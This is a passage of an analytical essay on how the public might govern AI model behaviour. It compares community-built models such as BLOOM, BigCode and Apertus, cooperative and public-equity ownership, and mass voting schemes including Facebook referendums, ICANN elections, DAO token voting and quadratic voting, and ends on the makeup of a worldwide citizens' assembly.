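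The ASA is a better example to follow here, because it accepts complaints from anyone and focuses on what the advertiser does next. An AI council could respond to a complaint by asking each member's model the same question about many people, measuring how often it invents an accusation, and ordering changes if the rate exceeded an agreed limit. The council's staff would need access like that of the embedded evaluators.

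Outsiders are a bigger threat to an AI council than to IPSO. The *Financial Times*, which is outside IPSO, is no substitute for the *Daily Mail*, but many chatbots do the same work, and users who dislike a shared rule can download an open model that nobody supervises. The ASA deals with outsiders through the companies that sell advertising space. App stores and cloud providers could do the same for AI by refusing models that break the code, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon own many of these services and also sell their own models. They would need supervision to stop them using the code against competitors.

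Compulsory membership, which FINRA relies on, would bring in most commercial developers that would otherwise stay outside. Denmark applies a version of it to the press, but many British publishers fought much weaker legal pressure because they feared that politicians would end up influencing what they printed. Requiring a license to release a model that can break into computer networks resembles brokerage regulation, and few people would call it censorship, but requiring one for a model that discusses abortion or immigration is much closer to licensing a newspaper. A legislature could reasonably make membership compulsory for rules about capabilities such as hacking and leave rules about political topics to a voluntary code. Many disputes about model behavior would then fall under the voluntary code, which any developer could leave.

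## Does public, cooperative or community ownership give the public control of a model?

Because a developer owns its model, it can abandon a voluntary code. If a community had built the model, or the public owned it, there might be no company to persuade. Whether the public would then control the model depends on what that ownership includes.

Ownership can give people three separate things: the right to decide how the model behaves, a share of the income it earns, and access to its weights. The weights are the billions of numbers that a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers, so anyone who has them can run the model and retrain it. People can have one of the three without the others. Residents of Alaska get a yearly dividend from a state fund built on oil revenue, but the dividend gives them no vote on where oil companies drill. A programmer who downloads an open model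 can change her own copy, but that gives her no say in what the developer releases next.

### How BigScience made decisions

The best-documented case of community ownership is BLOOM, a language model trained on 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. A research collaboration called BigScience started work on it in January 2021 and released it in July 2022. In *BigScience* (2022), Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues give the fullest account of how the collaboration worked. They took part in it, and several worked for Hugging Face, the company that initiated it, but they are fairly frank about what went wrong.

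The French state paid for the computing. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that the project started after GENCI, France's national supercomputing agency, awarded it time on the Jean Zay supercomputer. BigDATAwire (2022) put the grant at five million processor hours, and ITPro Today's *Meet BLOOM* valued it at $3 million. In their application, the organizers emphasized openness, inclusion and responsibility. Akiki and colleagues mention no vote reserved for the state or French taxpayers on how the model should behave.

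The organizers looked for participants outside their own networks while the goals were still open. They approached grassroots organizations, advocacy groups, national libraries and universities, chosen for their expertise and location. Over 1,200 people registered, most of them as volunteers, and Akiki and colleagues could trace contributions to the released work to 365 of them. Participants lived in 38 countries but were still mainly researchers. Only 24 people answered a survey at the end; most had a background in computer science, and most worked with other computer scientists.

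The project started with ten working groups and grew to 30, covering subjects from engineering to law. Participants could join several groups or propose a new one. Groups made decisions by consensus, going ahead only after they had dealt with the concerns of everyone who was directly affected or had relevant expertise. The chairs were supposed to warn one another when a decision affected other groups. According to the survey, communication worked well within groups but much less well between them.

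The participants used this procedure for three sets of rules that bear on behavior.

A working group drafted the project's ethical charter by alternating live meetings with written comments, because people argued about the definitions of values with some emotion. Few others joined in until there was a first draft. The organizers used a questionnaire to adopt the final version so that they could reach people with no time for ethical debates, but this left less room for objections to single points. The charter commits the project to values such as inclusivity, openness and responsibility. In *Stronger Together*, Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues (2023) concede that such a charter is hard to enforce unless another document, such as a license, gives it legal force.

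Separate groups worked on finding, governing, preparing and analyzing the training texts. They chose the languages deliberately instead of using whichever ones turned up in web data, and held events where participants listed useful sources in their own languages.

When choosing a license for BLOOM, the BigScience participants first considered banning commercial use. Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022) explain in *Social Context of LLMs* that commercial use was hard to define and often had little to do with the risk of harm. The participants therefore wrote a Responsible AI License, which lets anyone use the model but prohibits particular uses. They based the prohibitions on their own opinions, scientific evidence and the European Union's draft AI Act. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a BigScience member posting as yjernite says the text came from "several conversations"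 among many of the participants, which sounds less formal than the questionnaire on the charter.

Consensus takes time, and the supercomputer was available only for a limited period. Ideally, the participants would have settled how to govern the data before looking for it, but the deadline forced them to do much of this work in parallel. When a milestone was close and the bottom-up process had not produced what was needed, Hugging Face often solved the problem by assigning its own resources. Two of its employees also managed the project, one of them full-time. Akiki and colleagues consider it "far from certain" that BigScience would have achieved what it did without the company's help.

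They don't list the decisions that Hugging Face's staff made in this way, so it is hard to tell whether the company only did the remaining work or also settled disagreements. But whoever can supply people at the last minute has a strong position in any argument about what those people should do. GENCI described the working groups as "orchestrated by Hugging Face". In the closing survey, participants asked for more steering, so at least some of them would have accepted more central control.

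### BLOOM after the workshop

BigScience held its last workshop on May 27, 2022, and released BLOOM in early July. The community that had adopted the charter was therefore already dispersing when the public got the model. Some working groups carried on for a while, but Jernite and colleagues described the collaboration as winding down and encouraged others to continue its work.

The organizers had considered setting up a legal entity, which could have raised money and hired staff, but decided against it mainly because it would have taken too long. An informal project was also easier to join, since many participants who worked in industry would otherwise have needed their managers' formal approval. But without a legal entity, no organization inherited the community's authority over the model.

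Formally, the community kept some of that authority. The license, published by BigScience (2022), reserves the right to update the model and to restrict uses that break the rules, and it obliges users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. It identifies the holder of these rights only as "the participants of BigScience". Over a thousand volunteers can't easily agree on an update or a lawsuit after their project has ended. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) raises the same problem with an example in which another company improves a BigScience model and somebody uses the improved version to harass a person online. It is unclear whether the victim or BigScience could sue over the breach of the license, or only the company that improved the model.

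The license also governs what users do, not how the model behaves. One clause prohibits users from spreading text written by BLOOM without disclosing that a machine wrote it. BLOOM will produce the text either way. A user who deletes the disclosure breaks the contract, but there may be nobody checking for violations.

Suppose a citizens' assembly took charge of BLOOM and decided how it should respond to a suicidal user. The assembly could have engineers train and publish a new version, but it could not withdraw the old one, because the license grants irrevocable rights and the weights are on other people's computers. OpenAI, by contrast, runs ChatGPT on its own servers, so when it changes the model, every user gets the new behavior. A body in charge of an open model can decide only about the official version, and its rules will reach only the people who choose to use that version. Many of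 them will use it through a product whose maker has retrained it.

Open weights give people a different kind of control, because they can change their own copy of a model. BLOOM's languages include Basque (GENCI, 2022), so a group of Basque speakers who disliked how the model wrote could retrain it without asking anyone, as long as they respected the license. They would need computers and expertise, and their changes would affect only their copy. This is useful to a community that wants its own model, but not to a public that wants one rule for the chatbot everyone uses.

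### BigCode's steering committee

BigCode, the successor to BigScience, was much clearer about who made the final decisions. Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow announced the project in September 2022 to build open models that write computer code. The main account of its governance is *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023). Eight of the nine authors worked for Hugging Face or ServiceNow.

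Anyone with a professional research background and enough time could apply, and 675 people had joined by May 2023. Members could join any working group and take part in its decisions. If a group couldn't settle a question, its leader tried to resolve it, and a steering committee decided if the leader couldn't. One person from each company led the committee, which also had to approve new working groups. The companies supplied the computing clusters and the equivalent of six full-time employees. Hughes and colleagues estimate that volunteers put in at least as much time as the employees, but the volunteers did not elect the committee's leaders.

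BigCode also gave some power to people outside the project. Its training data came from code that programmers had published on GitHub, a site for sharing software. BigCode built a tool that let them check whether their code was in the dataset and ask for its removal. By the time BigCode processed the data for its main model, StarCoder, 44 people had opted out. This number is tiny for a dataset of this size, which may mean that few programmers objected or that few knew about the tool. In interviews and workshops with 50 people, nobody wanted to opt out, but some programmers who had opted out said BigCode should have asked for permission first. Opting out also didn't guarantee that every copy was removed, because other programmers may have copied the same code into their own projects.

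This is the kind of individual choice about data that consent assemblies are supposed to replace with a collective one. It gave programmers no influence over what StarCoder would write or refuse to write. The license does restrict some uses of the model, such as producing malware, and anyone who passes on a modified version has to include similar restrictions.

BigCode lasted longer than BigScience and released a second generation of models. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) still presents the governance card as an example for other projects. Two companies with staff and computers can keep a project going in a way that a thousand volunteers can't. But relying on them means that the community has authority only when the companies' representatives agree with it.

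### Apertus and the EPFL assembly

A state can avoid depending on companies by building a model itself, as Switzerland did with Apertus, released in 2025. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) attributes the decision to the launch of Alps, a publicly funded supercomputer with 11,000 advanced chips. The developers wanted Switzerland to keep control of a technology they expected to become more important, and to show that researchers could build a large model responsibly. They made Apertus fully open, so a public body in charge of it would face the same limits as one in charge of BLOOM.

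Apertus's counterpart to a model specification is the Swiss AI Charter, which appears in the model's technical report, *Apertus* (2025). The first version, from August 2025, is meant to turn Switzerland's constitutional values and democratic traditions into concrete criteria for training. The preamble also commits the developers to adapting the charter through "participatory refinement", but does not specify who would participate, how often, or who would make the final decision. Until they settle this, the developers decide how Apertus behaves, much as staff do at OpenAI and Anthropic, although they work in public institutions and have no investors to satisfy.

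Swiss citizens have an unusually strong power, since 100,000 signatures are enough to force a national vote on amending the constitution. But such a vote would be a very cumbersome way to change how a chatbot answers questions.

A citizens' assembly would be more practical, and Switzerland has held one on AI. The AI Center at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne that helped develop Apertus, organized the assembly with the University of Geneva in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how it chose the members. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the people who received a letter, 734 completed a survey, and 177 of those were willing to attend. A weighted lottery picked 40 of them, with political views among the criteria.

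The members met for four days over two weekends and wrote 20 proposals on five issues: the role of the state, education, work, traceability and responsible practices. Their requests included a federal AI office, labels for work created by humans and long-term research funding. They addressed some proposals to politicians and others to society at large, but they addressed no group of proposals to the developers of Apertus, although the university hosting them had helped build it.

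Some of the members' statements would have been easy to use. In their closing message, for example, they urged people to avoid humanizing AI, even though it can imitate human characteristics. The developers could turn this into a rule that Apertus must not claim to have feelings, or decide that it was about how people should treat AI and required no change to the model. They have no duty to respond, so they don't have to do either. The first charter was three months old when the assembly met, so the members could not have influenced it. EPFL and its partners could still ask a second assembly to revise the charter, and promise beforehand to answer each proposal.

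The survey suggests why there has been little pressure to do this. Of the respondents, 57 percent had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 percent for technology companies. People who trust the researchers may be content to let them write the rules. But only about one in ten of the people invited took part, and people can trust an institution to develop AI without wanting it to decide alone what the AI should say.

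### The Public AI cooperative

The members of a cooperative own it and elect its management. One Project cites PublicAI, which is building AI infrastructure in Switzerland as a consumer cooperative, as evidence that publicly owned AI already exists. It gives the example one sentence and doesn't say how many members PublicAI has or what they vote on. A cooperative can have seven members or two million, so the example is weak evidence of public control.

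Swiss law gives each member of a cooperative one vote, however much money they have put in. Members elect the board, approve the accounts and can amend the articles of association. These rights don't include a vote on how a model behaves. Members who disliked how their cooperative's chatbot discussed immigration could replace the board at the next general meeting, or amend the articles so that changes in the model's behavior need their approval. Both options are slow and work only if enough members turn up to vote.

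A cooperative that provides infrastructure may also run models that somebody else has trained. Its members could then influence behavior by choosing which models to offer, which system prompt to use and what to filter, without the enormous cost of training a model. But the developer would still determine the tendencies a model acquires in training. If the developer stopped publishing new models, the members would have to make do with the old ones.

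Publicly owned models with a permanent governing body of citizens are hard to find in 2026. Governments have put much more effort into public computing, such as the European Union's AI Factories and the National AI Research Resource in the United States. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, supports shared public computing but warns that it moves the risk of capture instead of removing it. Whoever writes the rules for allocating computer time now decides who gets to build a model, instead of private investors. In BigScience's case, the state never told participants what BLOOM should say, but the terms of the computing grant determined how long they could spend discussing the question.

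### One Project's case for public equity

One Project proposes giving the public equity in every AI company above a certain size, including those that already lead the field. This "governing share" would be large enough to influence a company's direction, and the public would exercise it through participatory institutions independent of the government of the day. One Project suggests several legal forms, including public investment funds, community trusts and golden shares, which carry special rights such as a veto over particular decisions. Under its plan, a new Global AI Assembly would hold the equity.

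The main argument for ownership is that it can change a company's incentives. A regulator can prohibit a harmful product, but the company still has a reason to look for ways around the prohibition. One Project uses American radio as an example. In the 1920s, Congress treated the airwaves as public property and required broadcasters to serve the public, but industry lobbyists weakened those requirements over several decades. One Project argues that the public could have resisted from the inside if it had held governing shares in the broadcasters. One Project also argues that public ownership is fair because companies train their models on what humanity as a whole has written.

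It treats income separately. A public dividend would collect part of AI's productivity gains across the whole economy, and citizens would decide together how to spend it. This separation is sensible because a public that depends on an AI company's profits has mixed motives. If a chatbot company's dividend paid for their neighbors' child care, assembly members would have the same reason as any other shareholder to reject a rule against flattery. A dividend drawn from many industries weakens that reason, though the rule would still lower the value of the public's equity in the company.

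Under the proposal, shareholders would have only indirect influence over a model's answers. They elect directors, who appoint the managers who approve the model specification. One Project doesn't explain how a citizens' assembly would influence the managers' decisions. A golden share might give it that power, if the company's statutes required the assembly's consent for any change to the specification. The assembly could then block a bad rule, but it would need a further right to propose a better one.

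One Project's favorite precedent is Germany, which has had workers on company boards for 75 years without losing its competitiveness. One Project notes that workers hold half the seats. In the large companies where they do, the chair has a tie-breaking second vote, and the shareholders can normally make sure that the chair is one of theirs. Workers therefore have considerable influence but can't outvote the owners. Citizens with half the seats on an AI company's board would be in the same position unless the law gave them the deciding vote.

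There is also little evidence that people want this remedy. One Project cites a Blue Rose Research poll in which 66 percent of Americans supported citizen panels that help set rules for AI, but a legislature could create such panels without buying any shares.

### Cost, weaker models and political control

Critics can object that the public can't afford any of this. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, sympathize with democratic control of AI, but they note that training the largest models can cost more than a billion dollars and conclude that no community process can realistically overcome such barriers. They recommend that communities focus on adapting existing models to their needs. BLOOM and Apertus partly answer this objection, because in both cases a state's supercomputer removed the largest expense. One Project expects the opportunity to acquire equity in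 existing companies to come in a crisis, and proposes that the government demand shares when an AI company needs a bailout or a regulatory rescue. This would make the shares affordable, but the public would have to wait for a crisis, and a government negotiating a hurried rescue may care more about keeping the company alive than about the rights of a citizens' assembly.

A second difficulty is that publicly or communally built models tend to arrive late. BigCode set out to match Codex, a coding model OpenAI described in 2021. Its StarCoder model matched or beat the version of Codex that OpenAI sold on a range of tests, but not until May 2023. If most people prefer a newer commercial model, the public ends up with full control of a model that few people use. Supporters of Apertus can answer that a public model doesn't have to be the best to be good enough for a school or a government office,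 where the institution chooses the model and can value openness over performance. One Project's plan avoids the problem because the public would own part of the leading developers. One Project answers the worry that democratic control would slow those developers down by saying that an assembly can produce a policy within weeks and that slowing reckless development is part of the aim. Weeks may be fast enough for a general rule but are too slow for an urgent correction, so the company's staff would still need authority to act first and report to the assembly afterwards.

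The most serious worry is political control. A government that owns a chatbot used by millions of voters could adjust what it says about the opposition, and few users would notice. One Project insists that public ownership must not mean an AI that "answers to whoever won the last election". It would give the shares to institutions that no administration controls, whose members are chosen by lottery and have no donors to please. But somebody still has to appoint the secretariat, pay the bills and decide which questions the assembly considers, and One Project doesn't describe how it would keep a determined government from taking over those tasks. Lovén is also wary of national AI programs, which in his view have tended to fall under the influence of the large domestic suppliers that win the contracts.

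Open weights offer some protection against government interference. If a government ordered the developers of Apertus to make the model favor the ruling party, researchers could compare the new version with the old one, publish the differences and keep using the old one. The government couldn't recall the old version because the license is irrevocable, which would also prevent a citizens' assembly from recalling a model.

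## Can users, members or token holders govern by vote?

A government or company that wants to steer a citizens' assembly needs to influence only a small group. Letting everyone vote would make the outcome harder to steer. The electorate could be all of a model's users, the registered members of an organization with one vote each, or the holders of a digital token with votes in proportion to their holdings. Organizations have tried all three, though hardly ever to decide how an AI model should behave.

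### Facebook's referendums

Between 2009 and 2012, Facebook held three votes on its terms of use and related policies. A result was binding only if more than 30 percent of users took part.

In the first vote, users chose between the existing documents and a new version. Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) reports that shortly before the polls closed, 0.32 percent of roughly 200 million users had voted, and about three-quarters of them preferred the new version. Facebook waived the 30 percent turnout threshold and adopted the new documents, an easy concession because it had proposed them. It also promised to consider lowering the threshold, as ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* reports, but had not lowered it three years later.

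In June 2012, only 342,632 of Facebook's 900 million users voted on its policies (Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012)). The third vote, that December, was on changes that included ending such votes. Facebook reported that 589,141 of the 668,872 voters wanted to keep the existing policies (Schrage's *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012)). Turnout was below 0.07 percent, so Facebook treated the vote as advisory and adopted the changes.

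Facebook had a billion users, so the threshold required about 300 million votes, nearly the population of the United States at the time. Users had a week to compare long legal documents in a vote that would almost certainly not count, so the turnout is weak evidence of how many would vote on a clear question with a binding result. Researchers had called the 2009 vote "democracy theatre", according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*.

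### ICANN's worldwide election

ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names, tried electing representatives instead. In October 2000, internet users chose five of its 19 directors, one for each region of the world. ICANN mailed every applicant a code to check that voters were real. About 158,000 people registered online, 76,183 activated their membership with the code, and 34,035 voted.

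That was a turnout of 45 percent of activated members, but less than 0.01 percent of the world's internet users. Observers from the Carter Center (2000), which monitors elections, judged the vote reasonably free, open and competitive. They also reported that ICANN's overloaded server may have kept thousands of people from registering, and that codes arrived late or not at all in countries with unreliable mail.

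The electorate was spread very unevenly across regions. ICANN's *Final Total of Activated At Large Members* (2000) lists 38,246 people in Asia and the Pacific but only 315 in Africa, where the winner needed just 67 votes. The Carter Center observers noted that publicity was much more extensive in some countries and affected the regional results. When people must register before voting, signing up supporters can matter as much as persuading voters.

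Protecting voters' privacy caused problems too. ICANN refused to give candidates the names of registered voters, and critics complained that candidates could not campaign effectively as a result (HPCwire, 2000). The encryption meant to protect members' privacy led to two breakdowns during the voting, according to the Carter Center's *Report on the Global, On-line, Direct Elections*.

Voters in North America and Europe elected two outspoken critics of ICANN's management, whom its staff probably would not have appointed. But the five elected directors could not outvote the other 14, and ICANN never repeated the election. In 2001, its study committee proposed limiting the electorate to domain name holders. ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, opposed any direct elections. In his *President's Report* (2002), he argued that there was no global voting pool and no consistent way to verify identity, and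 that a self-selected electorate invited capture and fraud. He thought governments had a better claim to represent the public than a few thousand volunteers. The elected directors left when their terms ended in December 2002.

Lynn had an interest in the outcome, since two of the elected directors were his critics. The Carter Center had also found no sign of manipulation. But a developer that held a worldwide vote on its chatbot would have the same difficulty telling voters apart, and would also have to deal with software that can open thousands of accounts.

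### Turnout in large cooperatives

A cooperative has a register of members, which solves much of ICANN's identity problem but doesn't make most members vote.

Only 4.93 percent of eligible members, or 61,122 people, voted in 2026 at Coventry Building Society, a British lender owned by its customers (*AGM results*, 2026). Nationwide, a much larger lender, recorded about 668,000 votes for or against its annual accounts (*Results of AGM*, 2025). Nationwide (2025) called its total the highest for a decade, but that was roughly 4 percent of its more than 16 million members. Even a merger that would end Southern Co-op's independence drew only 16,091 votes from about 300,000 members, according to Convenience Store. In the United States, Oklahoma State University Extension's *How democratic is your cooperative* cites a study that found average participation of slightly over 6 percent.

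These percentages are hard to compare because cooperatives send ballots to different shares of their members. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, found that retail cooperatives sent ballot papers to between 1 and 62 percent of members in elections open to the whole membership.

Migros, a Swiss supermarket chain, did much better in 2022, when its leaders wanted to lift its 1928 ban on selling alcohol. More than 630,000 members voted, a turnout of 29 percent, according to Le News' *Migros to stay alcohol free after clear no vote* (2022). Lifting the ban required a two-thirds majority, but 74 percent voted to keep it (IamExpat's *All 10 Migros cooperatives vote against allowing alcohol in stores*). Migros had offered voters free chocolate, which may have helped. The question was also simple, members could easily picture what lifting the ban would mean, and the leadership had to accept the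 outcome of the vote.

A vote on whether a chatbot should carry advertising might attract similar interest, but a vote on how the model should handle a false premise in a question probably wouldn't, although it could affect far more conversations.

When few members know much about a question, the board's advice strongly influences the vote. Nationwide's members voted 532,151 to 75,939 against a candidate whom other members had nominated (Nationwide's *AGM results*). They may have preferred the board's candidates on merit, but most had probably never heard of him. Members can still raise their own subjects. In 2025, individual members of Britain's Co-op Group proposed a motion on trading with Israel, and 72.8 percent voted for it, though such motions only advise the board (Co-op's *2025 motions* (2025)).

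| Vote | People entitled to vote | Votes cast | Turnout | Was the result binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, December 2012 | Over 1 billion users | 668,872 | Under 0.07% | No |
| ICANN, 2000 | 76,183 activated members | 34,035 | 45% | Yes, for five of 19 seats |
| Migros, 2022 | Members of ten regional cooperatives | Over 630,000 | 29% | Yes |
| Southern Co-op merger, 2026 | About 300,000 members | 16,091 | About 5% | Yes |

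### How token holders vote

Facebook could set aside a vote because its staff had to carry out the result. Token voting can remove that step. A token is a unit of a digital asset recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. In a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, token holders vote on changes to shared software and on how to spend a common fund. At Compound, a lending service, the procedure in 2024 had four parts:

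1. **Proposal.** Anyone with at least 25,000 votes could submit a change, written as code that the software could run.
2. **Delegation.** Token holders could vote themselves or assign their votes to a delegate while keeping the tokens.
3. **Quorum.** A proposal needed a majority and at least 400,000 votes in favor, equal to 4 percent of all tokens.
4. **Execution.** After a waiting period, the software carried out the change without a manager's approval.

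Anyone can buy tokens, so a few wealthy holders can end up with most of the votes. In 2022, Chainalysis reported that in ten large DAOs, fewer than 1 percent of holders had 90 percent of the voting power. The same year, Robin Fritsch, Marino Müller and Roger Wattenhofer found that a few accounts also held most of the votes in Compound and two other DAOs, but that these accounts rarely overturned what smaller voters wanted. Tom Barbereau and colleagues, who studied financial DAOs in 2023, found that holders seldom used their voting rights and called the result minority rule. These figures are approximate because one person can have several accounts and one exchange can hold tokens for thousands of customers.

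A determined minority can use these rules to win a vote over common funds. In July 2024, a group of investors known as the Golden Boys proposed moving 499,000 of Compound's tokens, worth about $24 million, from the common fund into an investment vehicle they had set up. The proposal passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636, and only about 13 percent of all tokens were voted. Opponents called this an attack, but the group had followed the rules. It dropped the plan only after negotiating a different scheme to pay token holders.

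In April 2022, an attacker borrowed about $1 billion in digital assets and used them to get more than two-thirds of the voting power at Beanstalk, another financial project. He then approved his own proposal to hand over Beanstalk's funds and repaid the loan, all in a single transaction. Beanstalk lost about $182 million. Compound's rules prevent this kind of attack by counting the tokens that people held before voting began.

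An AI project could use the same precaution, but a company could still buy tokens in advance. The winning votes at Compound were worth about $33 million at the time. The maker of a flattering companion chatbot might pay that much to remove a rule against flattery, and could sell the tokens afterwards.

Automatic execution is also harder for AI. Software can transfer money or switch a chatbot to a different system prompt as soon as a vote ends. But if voters want the model itself to become less flattering, engineers have to train it, test it and judge whether it has changed enough.

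### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting is meant to limit how much influence wealth can buy. A voter who spends *x* tokens on a question gets √*x* votes, so one vote costs 1 token, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. Because each additional vote costs more than the last, voters have a reason to save their tokens for the questions they care about most.

Suppose one holder spends 10,000 tokens to abolish a rule against flattery, and 100 others spend 50 each to keep it. With one vote per token, the rule is abolished by 10,000 votes to 5,000. With quadratic voting, each holder's votes equal the square root of the tokens they spend, so the first holder gets 100 votes, the others get about 7 each, or 707 together, and the rule survives.

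He can reverse the result by opening 100 accounts and putting 100 tokens in each. Each account gets √100 = 10 votes, for a total of 1,000. In general, someone who divides *T* tokens equally among *n* accounts gets *n* × √(*T*/*n*) = √(*nT*) votes. If he opened 10,000 accounts with one token each, he would have 10,000 votes, the same number as with one vote per token.

Quadratic voting works only if the organizers know which accounts belong to the same person. Even then, a wealthy token holder could pay 99 real people to vote with his tokens. Organizers can reduce the advantage of wealth further by giving every verified person the same number of voting credits, which nobody can buy. Someone with 100 credits could spend 81 to cast nine votes on how a model talks to suicidal users, leaving 19 for everything else. Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used such a system in 2019 to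 rank spending bills.

### What proof of identity costs in privacy

Organizers can check identity documents, but this creates a list of who registered to vote on, say, how a chatbot discusses abortion, and it excludes people without documents. Asking existing members to vouch for new ones removes the need for documents but reveals who knows whom.

World, a project that Sam Altman co-founded, uses iris scans to prevent people from enrolling twice. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises and converts the pattern into a code, which World compares with the codes of everyone already enrolled. The person can later prove that she is enrolled without revealing which record is hers. A different one-time marker for each vote would prevent her from voting twice on the same question and keep her votes on different questions from being linked.

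This protects voters much better than a list of names, but World has to keep some information derived from users' eyes to recognize them when they return. It now splits this information among several organizations so that none holds a complete code. Users still have to trust the device and those organizations, and they can't replace their irises after a leak as they could a password. Spain's data protection authority ordered World in March 2024 to stop collecting data in Spain, and Brazil's later banned it from paying people for scans because payment can undermine free consent.

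A scan also can't show that the enrolled person is the one deciding how to vote, since she may have sold her account or be following someone's instructions. If OpenAI used World to verify voters, its chief executive would have an interest in the company that kept the electoral roll.

### Has any vote changed a model?

No vote by token holders or verified persons appears to have changed how a widely used AI model behaves. World's white paper raises the possibility of combining token votes with one vote per verified person, but World runs an identity network, not a chatbot. In 2024, token holders of two AI projects, Fetch.ai and SingularityNET, voted to merge their tokens, but that decision was about money and organization, not what a model should say.

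Bittensor comes somewhat closer. It pays people in tokens for AI work, such as training or running models. Participants called validators score this work, and scores from validators with more tokens behind them carry more weight. Token holders therefore influence which models earn money, and developers adapt their models to get better scores. But validators usually run scoring software written by whoever manages the task. Token holders mostly choose where to put their money, and they aren't asked to approve rules for model behavior, such as rules on flattery or suicide.

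The clearest case of votes changing a model is still Anthropic's 2023 public exercise, but only a selected sample of people could take part.

### Open to all, but poorly informed

Voting has two advantages over an assembly chosen by lottery. Everyone on the roll can take part, while a lottery leaves out nearly everyone. Staff also find it harder to sway voters, whom they never meet in a drafting session. Migros's members overruled their leaders, which might have been much harder for a few dozen people who had worked with those leaders for months.

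Even when there is a vote, staff usually write the question. In the dispute over how a model should respond to suicidal users, a company could ask whether the model should "refer people to professional help" or whether it should "end the conversation", and get opposite answers about the same rule. Voters would also decide without hearing from clinicians or people who have been suicidal, and they would have little reason to read about the issue when one vote among thousands is unlikely to change the result.

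Delegation could help people who lack the time to vote themselves. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces research on AI tools that match voters with delegates who hold similar views. But the developer of the matching tool might have a stake in the result of a vote on AI behavior.

Low turnout is a problem even when many people vote. If a chatbot with a billion users had the turnout of Facebook's last referendum, almost 670,000 people would vote, many more than any assembly could hold. But the voters would be the users who cared enough to take part, including supporters mobilized by organized groups. A random sample of 1,000 users would probably give a better picture of what users think.

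In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) identify many points at which people could vote, from whether to build a system to which data and training goals to use. They acknowledge that most of the people affected are not experts, and recommend deliberation or representation by organizations with technical knowledge. Their framework compares ways of combining preferences, but they have not tested it with voters.

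An organization could also let an assembly write the options and everyone else choose between them. Ireland did something similar on abortion when a citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitution and 66 percent of voters approved a change in a 2018 referendum. For a chatbot, the assembly could hear from clinicians and draft two workable rules for conversations about suicide, and users could then vote on a question the company had not written. But Ireland had an electoral register, and 64 percent of the people on it voted.

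## Who is the public for a model used worldwide?

A chatbot used worldwide has no electoral register like Ireland's. Its users live under many governments, so no existing electorate matches them, and no single government could carry out the result of a vote on the chatbot. OpenAI reported a billion monthly ChatGPT users in June 2026, and Landemore cites similar numbers for Google's and Meta's AI assistants.

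International bodies usually avoid the question of who the public is by letting leaders speak for their people. KT Press' *Kagame Co-Chairs Global Commission Pushing for AI Benefits to Reach Everyone* (2026) quotes Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, as saying that AI's benefits will compound "if we all have a voice". He was speaking as co-chair of the AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN's telecommunications agency launched in July 2026. The commission has more than 40 founding members, including heads of state, technology executives and leaders of international organizations. A citizens' assembly would give the seats to ordinary people instead, but someone would have to decide how to divide them.

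### A hundred seats for eight billion people

The world has about 8.2 billion people, so each seat in an assembly of 100 represents 82 million. Only about 20 countries have that many people. If organizers draw the 100 members at random, weighted by population, the probability that a country with a share *s* of the world's people gets no seat is (1 − *s*)¹⁰⁰.

| Country | Population | Average seats out of 100 | Chance of no seat | Average seats out of 1,000 |
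|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.46 billion | 17.8 | Almost zero | 178 |
| United States | 347 million | 4.2 | 1% | 42 |
| Nigeria | 238 million | 2.9 | 5% | 29 |
| Germany | 84 million | 1.0 | 36% | 10 |
| United Kingdom | 70 million | 0.85 | 43% | 8.5 |
| Rwanda | 15 million | 0.18 | 84% | 1.8 |

Organizers could guarantee every country a seat, but the UN has 193 member states, so the assembly would have to be much larger. Suppose it had 500 seats, with one for each state and the other 307 shared by population. India would get about 56 members, or one for every 26 million people, while Tuvalu would get one for its roughly 10,000 people.

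A country's absence from the assembly matters less if members don't act as national delegates. A Kenyan farmer may understand a Ugandan farmer's problems better than a Ugandan banker does. But some disputes about model behavior are national, such as how a chatbot should describe a contested border. A country with no member in the assembly would have good reason to reject its answer to such a dispute.

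An AI company might prefer to allocate seats by where its users live. With a billion users, each of the 100 seats would represent 10 million. If 150 million users lived in the United States (an invented figure), Americans would get 15 seats instead of four. About 2.2 billion people are still offline, according to KT Press. They would get 27 seats in an assembly based on population, but none in an assembly based on users. China would also lose nearly all its seats in an assembly for ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't offer there.

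Users have the better claim to decide questions such as a chatbot's tone, which hardly affects anyone else. But persuasion and cyberattacks can also harm people who have never opened the chatbot, and a public made up only of users would leave them out. Defining that public would also depend on the company's figures, because only the company knows how many users it has and where they live.

### How the Global Assembly found its members

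Organizers have already tried a worldwide lottery. The Global Assembly brought together 100 people in 2021 to discuss the climate and ecological crisis and send proposals to COP26, that year's UN climate conference in Glasgow.

No list of the world's inhabitants exists, so the organizers chose locations before choosing people. On June 24, 2021, they selected 100 points on the globe by lottery, using NASA's population density data, according to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*. They then looked for a community organization near each point to recruit people there by random methods (Carnegie Endowment (2023)). They planned for 60 members to come from Asia and 17 from Africa, and for 70 of the members to be living on $10 a day or less, according to e-mc2.gr's *Global citizens’ assembly to be chosen for UN climate talks*.

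This method works without a register and reaches people whom online registration would miss, as ICANN's election largely missed Africa. But it relies on the local organizations, and if one of them approaches mostly people it already knows, only the choice of town is random.

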